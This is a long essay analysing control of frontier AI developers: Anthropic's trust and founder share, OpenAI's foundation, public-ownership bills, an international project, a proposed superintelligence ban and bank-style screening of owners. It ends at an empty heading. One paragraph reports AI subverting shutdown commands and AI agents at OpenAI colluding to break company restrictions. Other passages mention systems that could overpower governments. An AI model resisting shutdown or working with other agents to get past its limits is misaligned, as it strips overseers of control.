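A buyer could still gain board seats if the founders disagreed. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Seven founders who all vote cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, but six can split three to three. This is a sensible way to break a tie when thousands of investors own the Class A shares. But if one buyer owned them all, the Class F share would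 vote the same way, giving that buyer 100% of the votes. The buyer could then fill three seats, though the trust's four directors would still be a majority.

The founders could also sell their shares. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of them, about 1.7 billion in total, although these figures include stock options and some shares that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes on behalf of others. Anyone buying every Class A share would have to buy theirs. A founder can give away 98% of these shares and keep a place in the LLC, but a founder who sells too many can lose that place, and the Class F share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. The structure therefore protects much better against a hostile buyer than against founders who want to sell.

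Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Anyone who owned all the Class A shares could then win any general vote. But if the three seats the trust doesn't control were spread evenly across the groups, that owner would need three annual elections to fill them all, and the trust would still choose the other four directors. Neither the owner nor the trust could amend the charter without the other.

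### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a yearlong search. Since then, the trustees in office have chosen new ones, as the directors of many nonprofit hospitals do. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), which two of the company's outside lawyers wrote with a Yale law professor who helped them design the trust. Each trustee serves for one year at a time.

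Trustees may have no financial stake in Anthropic, a clear rule that outsiders could check. The company also wants them to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, which leaves far more room for choice. The first group included Paul Christiano, who founded a research centre devoted to aligning AI with human intentions. The trust's membership has since moved away from AI safety research without any change in the rules. In late October 2026, the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on national security, and the fifth seat was empty. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

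One-year terms make it easy to drop a trustee who has lost interest, but they also make it easier for a faction to take over. If the trustees decide by majority vote, any three who agree could decline to reappoint the other two and choose like-minded successors. Within a year they could control the whole trust, and could then start replacing directors.

The trust also has to be independent of the company it oversees. The Information reported that in August 2026 one trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he acted improperly, but trustees who hope for a senior job at Anthropic have a reason not to annoy its executives. Barring trustees from working there for a few years after they leave the trust would be a simple remedy.

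Trustees have little direct power over what Anthropic does. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit notes, but they can replace most of the directors who could. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they have no authority over daily management. They receive advance notice of certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares.

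Even the power to appoint directors helps only if the trustees use it. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. In early October, shortly before the listing, the board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, so the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to appoint. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie.

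### Who can change the arrangement

Under the 2023 terms, the trustees could amend the arrangement with the stockholders. They could also amend it with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe, and the required supermajority grew over time.

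Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks the failsafe makes the trust workable. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that trustees will push the company in their own direction, but not too far, if they know investors can throw them out. But the failsafe also weakens the trust's ability to stop a dangerous but very profitable release, because investors would be most eager to use it then.

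This description of the failsafe was probably out of date by the time of the listing. In the charter as amended in September 2026, loops found no way for other stockholders to override the trust. Even converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. Any override would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

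If that is correct, the failsafe has passed from investors to insiders, and investors may no longer be able to abolish the trust for the sake of profit. But a trust meant partly to supervise a company's leaders is weaker if those leaders and their staff can overrule it.

The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and finds that the first had no founder share, which left control with the trust. A later draft added a founder share, called Class F, with no expiry date. Outside investment had reduced Amodei's stake to roughly 2%, and The Information reported that the company wanted to balance the trust's powers with new voting rights for the founders.

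A reasonable argument for this change is that two bodies are harder to capture than one. But a company that writes its own eligibility rules can also rewrite them, and this one gave its founders new powers weeks before the public could buy shares. The people outside the company whom the trust is supposed to protect had no say.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T stock will end up with someone who does not share its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, although that duty is weak.

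### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation under the control of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. At that point the Foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. But only the Foundation can appoint directors. Someone who bought the other 74% could not have appointed any, and neither could someone who bought every Class A share in Anthropic. No one can buy the Foundation either, because a nonprofit has no shares to sell.

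State attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so OpenAI negotiated the change with those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both agreed not to oppose it, on terms that included these:

- When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission and not the stockholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can demand precautions or stop the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
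- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. Within a year, at least one more of the Foundation's directors also had to be someone who was not on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The rule for safety decisions is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. The terms also involve elected officials from the two states. Anthropic's trust has no comparable outside supervisor.

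However, the Foundation is not very separate from the company it supervises. Gioino reports that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so on most questions they supervise themselves. Fried suspects that OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to relax the terms if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### A single steward

Elon Musk runs SpaceX and alone controls it. The company took over his AI developer, xAI, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. The Information reported that Musk holds SpaceX stock with extra votes, and The Straits Times contrasts his control with the arrangement at Anthropic, where seven founders share power. SpaceX has no body like Anthropic's trust to choose most of its directors.

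Two of Musk's former partners objected to this kind of control long before. In 2017, when OpenAI's leaders were discussing how to set up a for-profit company, Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. That September, Ilya Sutskever wrote to him on behalf of himself and fellow founder Greg Brockman. They wrote that Musk had said he did not want to control the final technology, but his conduct in the negotiations suggested otherwise. They argued that OpenAI's purpose was partly to prevent an AI dictatorship, so it made no sense to build a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to".

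Sutskever and Brockman objected to depending on any one person's continued good intentions, so they didn't have to show that Musk would misuse control. In the same email, they also asked Sam Altman, who later became chief executive, why that title mattered so much to him. Musk withdrew his support and left the board in February 2018.

By this standard, Anthropic's structure is safer than SpaceX's, because no founder can direct the Class F share alone and the trust elects most of the board. The difference would shrink if four of the seven founders always voted together. Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings, and both are directors.

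### When the stewards dismissed the chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had a clear legal right to do this. No investor could outvote them, and their job was to put the mission before profit. But nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed their letter. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

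The directors had the votes, but they could not run the company without its staff. Earlier, Larkfield's engineers looked like a safeguard because they could refuse to help a bad owner. At OpenAI, employees used the same power to defeat the stewards. They also had money at stake, since they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. If AI systems could do the engineers' work, a board in the same position would probably win, whether or not it deserved to.

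Fried argues that dismissing Altman made OpenAI less safe by the standards of the directors who dismissed him. Altman ended up staying, while the directors who cared most about safety left, as did leading researchers who shared their concerns. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call people in the directors' position "self-appointed mission guardians" and find only one earlier example.

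When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion within months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

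These cases show that guardians can lose badly, but they are too few to show that guardians usually lose. OpenAI's directors also made avoidable mistakes. They gave staff almost no explanation and did not secure the support of Microsoft or senior managers before acting. A board that published its evidence and had a successor ready might do better. Anthropic's trust has not yet faced such a test, as Fried acknowledges.

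During a dispute with the US Department of Defense in February 2026, developers came under pressure from the government. A commentary on LexBlog observes that Anthropic visibly resisted the government's demands, at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which had the more elaborate governance structure, did not. It attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader rather than the company's legal form. This supports the case for chosen stewards in one respect, because it suggests that the character of the person in charge matters a great deal, but it also suggests that a trust or a foundation cannot supply that character.

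### A bid and a lawsuit

In February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the offer, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale. When the directors of an ordinary company refuse an offer, the bidder can often appeal directly to the stockholders, but the nonprofit had none.

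The structure kept a buyer out, as its designers intended. But the directors and executives would have had a personal reason to refuse even a good owner, because a new owner might have replaced them. So although the refusal is good evidence that stewards can keep control, it is very weak evidence for leaving control with them.

OpenAI's own leaders posed a greater threat to the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 they had proposed that the nonprofit own shares in the company but no longer control it. They gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the two attorneys general. Rules that keep out buyers don't prevent stewards from surrendering control themselves, and in this case public officials with authority over charities stood in the way.

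Musk also sued, claiming that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by turning the organisation he had funded towards profit. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them. On 18 May 2026 the jury found against Musk because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust.

It is uncertain how far a founder's promises about a mission bind whoever controls the organisation later, and whether a donor can enforce them. The time limit for suing is a separate problem, because an organisation may drift from its mission through many small changes, none of which seems worth a lawsuit. A donor who sues early may have too little evidence, but waiting for clear evidence may mean missing the deadline.

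### Unelected, and not always the same people

The obvious objection to stewards is that the public did not choose them and cannot remove them. If trustees decide by majority, three trustees and four founders could together fill every seat on Anthropic's board and win every general vote, which would give seven people control of a company whose products might affect billions.

Defenders can reply that the public doesn't choose who else might control a company either. It has no vote when founders sell to an investor, and it would have had none in Musk's bid for OpenAI. A steward who holds no shares and has a legal duty to consider the public is arguably an improvement on an owner who answers only to stockholders. The legislature can also still impose strict conduct rules on a company controlled by stewards. Anthropic has been fairly modest about its trust, calling it an experiment that it was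 "not yet ready to hold" out as a model for others.

That reply works well when the alternative is another private owner. It is less persuasive as a reason to trust stewards with decisions that a legislature or regulator could make, because voters can remove a government that decides badly.

Stewards also change. Fried argues that a governance structure has to work for decades, under successors who may be much less congenial than the people who set it up. Hall likewise asks that institutions outlast the people who run them. Anthropic's structure will rely more on the trust as the founders leave, so its long-term quality depends on trustees who choose one another. A court can hold the trustees to the trust's purpose, but Morley and colleagues mention only the company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders as having authority to enforce it. They do not mention the public, which the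 trust is meant to protect.

Some of these problems could be fixed while still leaving control with chosen stewards. Anthropic could publish the trust agreement so that outsiders would know who can override whom. An attorney general could receive the power to enforce the trust, as with a charity. An outside body, such as a scientific academy, could choose one or two of the five trustees, making it harder for a faction to pick all its own successors.

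These repairs would do little against a president, who can put pressure on a company without buying it. The trustees can choose directors who are likely to resist, but they cannot protect the company from losing its contracts or export licences. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This was a personal commitment, and a later chief executive could abandon it without amending the charter.

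## The case for public control, or for no one having control

The public did not choose Anthropic's trustees or the directors of OpenAI's foundation and cannot vote them out. Some American politicians conclude that only bodies that answer to the public should control a frontier AI developer. This exclusion rule would keep out Larkfield's investor, the founders, any trustees the founders might choose and every other private owner, whatever their intentions.

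Supporters of public control make two arguments, which lead to different policies. The first is that the public should share the proceeds of AI, because companies built their models from the writing, art and computer code of millions of people. The second is that a handful of executives should not settle questions that affect everyone. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont makes both arguments in a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The first argument supports paying people a dividend, which a government could fund from ordinary taxes without owning any part of the companies. Only the second gives the public a reason to want votes in how the companies are run.

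### Half the shares, or most of the board

U.S. Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give the public both. It would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. They would pay in newly issued shares until the government held half of every class of their stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100. The existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

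A fund run by a seven-member commission would hold the government's shares. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. The commission would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on each company's board. Those directors would have to promote goals such as public safety, worker welfare and fair competition, even when this hurts the other shareholders.

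Half the votes are enough to block a decision but not to force one through. If the tax had applied to Larkfield before the investor arrived, 51% of the private shares would have carried only about 25.5% of the votes, and the private owners together would have held exactly half. They could not have deleted the safety committee without the commission's support, and the commission would have needed some private votes to strengthen it. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders calls for this balance, with equal representation on each board so that the government can block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones.

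The bill would also weaken stewards that companies have chosen, such as Anthropic's trust. On a plain reading, Anthropic would have to give the fund a second Class T share, and the trust and the commission would then have to agree on who fills the trust's four board seats.

Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat from Michigan, goes further in his Senate campaign's plan, *First, Do No Harm*. He supports Sanders's half share, but he also wants publicly appointed or elected directors to hold a majority on each frontier developer's board, regardless of who owns the shares. The plan doesn't specify who would appoint these directors or which voters would elect them. These choices matter because directors appointed by the president would have different loyalties from those elected by the whole country.

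Both plans would also exclude some companies because of their other businesses. El-Sayed would make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta give up any controlling interest in a frontier developer. Sanders would give AI companies 90 days to separate from every other kind of business, so SpaceX would have to split from xAI.

### Sharing only the profits

In July, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a much smaller stake, without the board positions that Sanders wants. Sam Altman also suggested that other leading developers put similar stakes into a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. The public would receive a share of the profits, but control of the companies would not change.

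President Trump has shown interest in government stakes in AI companies but has not settled on a design. When TIME asked him about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The most likely model is the government's investment in the chipmaker Intel, in which it spent $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares and no seat on the board. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that officials also discussed putting AI shares into a sovereign wealth fund or into "Trump Accounts", which are investment accounts for children.

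A government can also take some control of a company and almost none of its profits. In 2025 the U.S. government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a single share that lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. A similar share in Larkfield could let the government stop a model's release without owning a significant part of the company.

| Proposal | Public's stake | Who would cast the public's votes | Public directors | Position in early December 2026 |
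|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% | A commission that the president appoints from congressional lists | As many as the fund's votes can elect | In committee |
| El-Sayed's plan | 50% | Not specified beyond Sanders's bill | A majority, whom officials appoint or voters elect | A campaign plan |
| OpenAI's idea | 5% | Not specified | None | Discussed, with no agreement |
| Trump's idea | Undecided | Undecided | None, if he follows the Intel deal | Under consideration |

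Sanders's bill has been with the Senate Finance Committee since June, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January and would then have to be reintroduced. Its prospects have improved because El-Sayed won his Senate race in November and the Democrats won both chambers, according to WSVN's *Progressive Democrat Abdul El-Sayed wins Michigan Senate race*. But Trump could veto it. Companies or their shareholders might also challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

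### A project of several governments

Other proposals would share public control among several countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its project on Intelsat, the consortium through which the United States and its partners built a satellite communications network. Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing developers to do the work, so a company like Larkfield might still build the models but would no longer decide what to build.

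The draft treaty names nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which provide essential parts of the chip supply chain. Other countries could join later by buying equity and accepting the rules. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it expects the United States to insist on that, and leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join later. It concedes that such a small group is unjust to most of the world's people.

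Votes would be proportional to equity, with the United States holding 52% and the other eight founders a combined 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights (the file that anyone would need to run it), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would need the support of at least five other founders to pass a major decision, and the other members could not pass one without the United States.

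The United States might be able to meet the two-thirds rule alone, because companies could buy equity but not vote it. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of that, just over two-thirds. Unless the treaty counted non-voting equity in the total, only the founders' condition would then restrain the United States, and Forethought's draft treaty omits it.

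In addition to votes, Forethought proposes placing half of the computing power outside the United States and giving the leader of every founding country a switch that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. These measures would protect the other members if an American government tried to seize the project.

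A country outside the project would receive a share of the profits and access to some models if it refrained from unauthorised frontier training and from attacking members. If it broke these conditions, it would lose all trade related to AI. The members would decide which countries met this eligibility rule.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, proposed a similar project in a 2025 paper on four institutions for frontier AI. A US-led partnership with allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs. Forethought's proposal, by contrast, defines the US role as a precise share of the votes. Belfield would exclude states mainly through hardware. Under a separate agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This would keep uncertified states from joining the project or building a rival.

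### When the government changes hands

The main objection to public control is that it passes to whoever wins the next election. American Action Forum warns that officials would use the government's stakes in companies, and its directors on their boards, to advance political agendas. Companies might compete for the White House's favour instead of making better products, and private directors might change their votes for fear of retaliation.

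Besides favouritism, public control of a frontier developer risks letting one election put both the company and its regulator in the same hands. In the Larkfield example, the president needed the company's owner, an ally, to change its charter. If the government held half the votes, a president who controlled them would need only a little help from private shareholders. If the president appointed most of the directors, those directors could dismiss the chief executive themselves.

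Voters can remove a president but not a founder who holds 50.1% of the shareholder votes. This favors public control only while elections still work, so it does not protect against a president who uses the developer's models to avoid losing power.

One way to meet the objection is to make the government's stake non-voting, so that a new president would inherit dividends but no votes. But the government would still profit from the growth of companies it regulates. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. A stake that large would give officials a reason to help the company grow, and a regulator might hesitate to delay a release that would raise the stake's value.

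A government can influence a company without holding votes in it. In November 2026 the White House was instrumental in getting Jensen Huang back as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government owned no stake in Nvidia. Non-voting stakes therefore add little to a president's power over a company, but they don't remove the power a president already has. They also leave private owners in control, so they address the argument about money but not the one about power.

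Sanders proposes an independent fund. Its commissioners would serve for five years, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own shares in an AI company, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one within five years of leaving. These rules would make it much harder for the companies to capture the commission.

The commission has much less protection from the president. The bill gives commissioners the same protection against dismissal that the Supreme Court struck down in *Trump v. Slaughter*, eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill. The commission's defenders could argue that casting shareholder votes is closer to managing investments than to enforcing the law, but it is far from certain that a court would agree.

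Another weakness is that the bill doesn't stagger the first terms, and anyone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the term. If the first seven commissioners took office together, all seven terms would end together every five years. A president whose party also led both chambers could then fill every seat from friendly lists, with four party members and three sympathetic independents. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president normally fills only two of the seven seats in one four-year term. A similar schedule would improve Sanders's commission, provided the president could not dismiss its members at will.

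Sharing control among several governments deals with the objection more directly, because no single election changes all of them. Forethought adds that the typical leader of a coalition of democracies is much less likely to want to rule as an autocrat than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting this, the chance that at least five of them would want it is about 0.09%, compared with 10% for a single leader. The real advantage is smaller, since the same crisis or political movement can affect several countries at once.

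This reasoning assumes that the leaders have equal votes. With 52% of the vote, the United States would decide all ordinary questions, so the project's safety on those questions would depend on the American president. The reasoning is strongest for deployment and access to the weights, where other governments would have a veto and a physical means of enforcing it. Even there, "deploy" must be read broadly enough to cover giving one official private access to a model. If that were an ordinary decision, the United States could approve it alone.

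### Making everyone ineligible

If neither owners nor governments can safely hold this power, perhaps nobody should have it. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit the most powerful kind of AI, whoever built it.

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The version they unveiled on 23 September instead covers systems that exceed human abilities across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also cover any system that could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

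Under the bill described in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute such a system. Work on other advanced models would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need its approval to deploy those models. The department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

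A ban avoids the hardest part of the case for exclusion, because officials have to judge machines rather than predict what any buyer or candidate will do. Critics think the bill's criteria for judging them are poor. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, partly supports this criticism. It lists subverting shutdown commands among the abilities to prohibit, and it describes AI agents at OpenAI that worked together to break the company's restrictions. Sanders and Casar could reply that such incidents are the reason to act now.

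*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, gives a reason to include governments in the ban. It starts from the premise that countries race for superintelligence because they believe the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If they are right, rivals have a strong reason to attack before they lose the race, and a country in a hurry is more likely to lose control of what it builds. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also overpower the domestic institutions meant to restrain its controllers.

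The danger to democracy does not depend on which party runs the project or how its leaders won office. Even scrupulous officials would hold a power that courts and legislators might be unable to take back. They would eventually hand it to successors, so screening the first officials would help only until then.

The argument depends on superintelligence giving its controllers a decisive advantage. If it turned out to be merely very useful, courts, legislatures and rival countries might still be able to restrain them, but the country would have had much less reason to race. The argument is therefore strongest against the people most eager for a national project. It is weaker against a project of several governments, though the founders' switches would have to work on a system capable of defeating armies.

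The usual objection to a ban is that other countries would keep developing AI. Trump gave this reason for rejecting calls to slow development, saying "Whoever wins AI wins". Katzke and Futerman answer that countries aware of the dangers would rather have no race than win one. Each would race only if it expected the others to, and an agreement with good monitoring could remove that fear. This is plausible if governments accept the dangers, but a government that thinks it can win safely does not have that preference.

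### Who could lift the ban

A ban still leaves someone with the power to end it. The pause on advanced models would end once the new department had working rules for reviewing them. The department would also judge whether a system counted as superintelligence. The president could dismiss the department's head, a cabinet member, at any time. A president who disliked the pause could appoint someone who would write lenient rules quickly and interpret the definition of superintelligence narrowly.

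The permanent ban would be harder to remove, but "permanent" means only that it has no expiry date. Unless Congress and the states added it to the Constitution, a later Congress and president could repeal it like any other statute, or create an exception for one government project. The exception may be the greater danger, because the project would have no lawful American rival while everyone else remained barred. Under the bill, the government would also have to seek international agreements, which would give other countries a reason to object and might make an exception harder to create.

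Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The day before he and Casar unveiled it, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", although he seemed to mean AI in general. Even if Congress passed the ban over Trump's veto, he would nominate the head of the department that enforced it.

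## Can the law screen owners?

A legislature that wants neither a ban nor public ownership could let private investors own frontier developers but vet each investor before it takes control. The usual tool is a suitability test, or "fit and proper" test, in which a regulator judges whether an owner or manager is honest, competent and financially sound. Banks have been subject to such tests for decades, and banking rules cover practical questions that a rule for AI would also raise, such as how small a stake can amount to control and what happens if the regulator misses its deadline.

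### Buying an American bank

The Change in Bank Control Act of 1978 covers anyone, American or foreign, who wants control of a bank insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act*, which contains the 1978 rules, defines control as the power to direct a bank's management or policies, or to vote 25% or more of any class of its voting shares.

A buyer must give the bank's federal regulator 60 days' written notice. The regulator can extend this period by 30 days at its discretion, then twice more by up to 45 days each time if it has a specified reason, such as missing information, for a maximum of 180 days. If it has not objected by the deadline, the buyer may go ahead.

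The notice must state the buyer's business history and finances over five years, any criminal convictions and the source of the money. It must also describe any plan to liquidate the bank, merge it, sell its assets or make another major change to its business, structure or management. The regulator investigates the buyer and normally invites public comments. It may refuse the purchase if the buyer's competence, experience or integrity suggests that their control would be against the interests of depositors or the public. It may also refuse if the purchase would harm competition, the bank's finances or the deposit insurance fund, or if the buyer withholds information.

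A regulator that refuses a buyer must explain why within three days. The buyer then has ten days to ask for a hearing before the agency, and can appeal the result to a federal court of appeals. The court sets aside findings that are arbitrary or capricious, or that were made in breach of the statute's procedures. This standard favours the regulator, which must still name a ground for refusal and support it with a record. The Federal Reserve, which reviews buyers of some banks and of bank holding companies, describes its aim as preventing identifiable and serious harm, and it does not look for the best available owner.

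In practice, the 25% threshold is often 10%. According to its staff manual, *Notice of Acquisition of Control* (2019), the FDIC presumes that a buyer with 10% of a class of voting shares controls a bank if the bank has registered its securities with federal authorities, as listed companies do, or if nobody else holds more. The buyer can try to rebut the presumption, for example by offering to sign an agreement to remain passive. The FDIC also adds together the shares of people who act in concert, and it presumes that this includes close relatives, a company and its controlling shareholder, and the parties to a voting agreement. Two allies with 6% each would therefore need approval for 12%. Someone who receives a controlling stake as a gift or inheritance must notify the FDIC within 90 days, and must sell if it objects.

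Under the manual, staff should make sure that a full business plan supports any significant change in strategy. In 2006, Congress gave regulators more time to study such plans and allowed them to refuse a buyer if the bank's prospects under the new owner were unsatisfactory. It did so partly because people were buying "stripped charters", banks that still had deposit insurance but no real business. American bank regulators can therefore judge what a buyer plans to do as well as who the buyer is. These rules don't mention AI, but if Larkfield had been a bank, the investor would probably have had to disclose the plan to abolish Larkfield's safety committee before buying the shares.

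### Influence without a majority

A company that controls a bank also comes under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which subjects it to permanent supervision rather than a single check. The act keeps most commercial companies from controlling banks. This exclusion rule resembles the separation of AI from other businesses in Sanders's bill.

The statute treats 25% of the votes as control and presumes that a company with less than 5% has none. For holdings between those figures, the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) takes into account other ties between the two companies.

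| Share of any class of votes | What else creates a presumption of control |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | A quarter of the board seats, or directors who can block major decisions |
| 10% or more | More than a quarter of the seats on a committee that can bind the company, or a campaign to elect a quarter of the board |
| 15% or more | A representative who chairs the board |

Business dealings also count toward control, because a customer or supplier that accounts for much of a bank's revenue or costs can strongly influence it. The rule quotes a federal court's view that control requires only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank". If the Federal Reserve preliminarily finds that a company controls a bank, the company has 30 days to end the relationship, apply for approval or contest the finding.

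This approach would suit AI developers, which depend on a few suppliers of computing power. But the Federal Reserve's tiers all begin with a voting stake, so they would miss a cloud provider like Amazon, whose Anthropic shares carry almost no votes. An AI version would need to count a large computing contract even when the supplier has no votes.

### Europe's closed list

The European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) requires notice from anyone who plans to acquire a "qualifying holding" in a bank. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) defines this as at least 10% of the capital or votes, or a smaller stake that allows significant influence. The owner must give notice again before reaching 20%, 30% or 50%. Supervisors have 60 working days to object. They can normally pause this period once while they wait for information, for up to 20 working days, or up to 30 for some foreign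 or unregulated buyers. If they do not object in time, the acquisition counts as approved, as in the United States. According to the European Banking Authority, supervisors cannot refuse to make a decision.

Supervisors consider five matters:

- the buyer's reputation
- the reputation, knowledge, skills and experience of the managers who will run the bank after the purchase
- the buyer's financial soundness
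- whether the bank will still be able to obey the rules, and supervisors to oversee it
- any reasonable suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing.

They may oppose a purchase only on reasonable grounds under these criteria, or because the buyer's information is incomplete. They may not consider whether the market needs the deal, and member states may not impose stricter approval requirements. The EU amended the directive in 2024, but a draft standard from the European Banking Authority (2025) on what buyers must file still uses the same five criteria.

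The directive also requires authorities to act if, after approval, a major shareholder's influence is likely to harm the sound management of the bank, and they may suspend the shareholder's votes. For AI, such a power would cover the opportunist who forms a dangerous plan only after the purchase. Suspending votes would also avoid a forced sale, since the owner would keep the shares and dividends.

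The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the most famous refusal in September 2024. In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB), which decides these cases in the euro area, had opposed former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi's stake in the Italian bank Banca Mediolanum, held through his company Fininvest. The ECB objected because of his conviction for tax fraud, according to Euronews (2024). The court found that Berlusconi had only kept a holding he acquired before the relevant rules became law in Italy (*Prudential supervision of credit institutions*, 2024).

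The problem in the case was timing, and the court did not hold that fraud is irrelevant to owning a bank. The same problem would arise for AI. A screening law passed in 2027 might not apply to people who already control frontier developers unless it expressly covered them, and a law that did would be harder to defend.

### Reactors, stations, casinos and weapons

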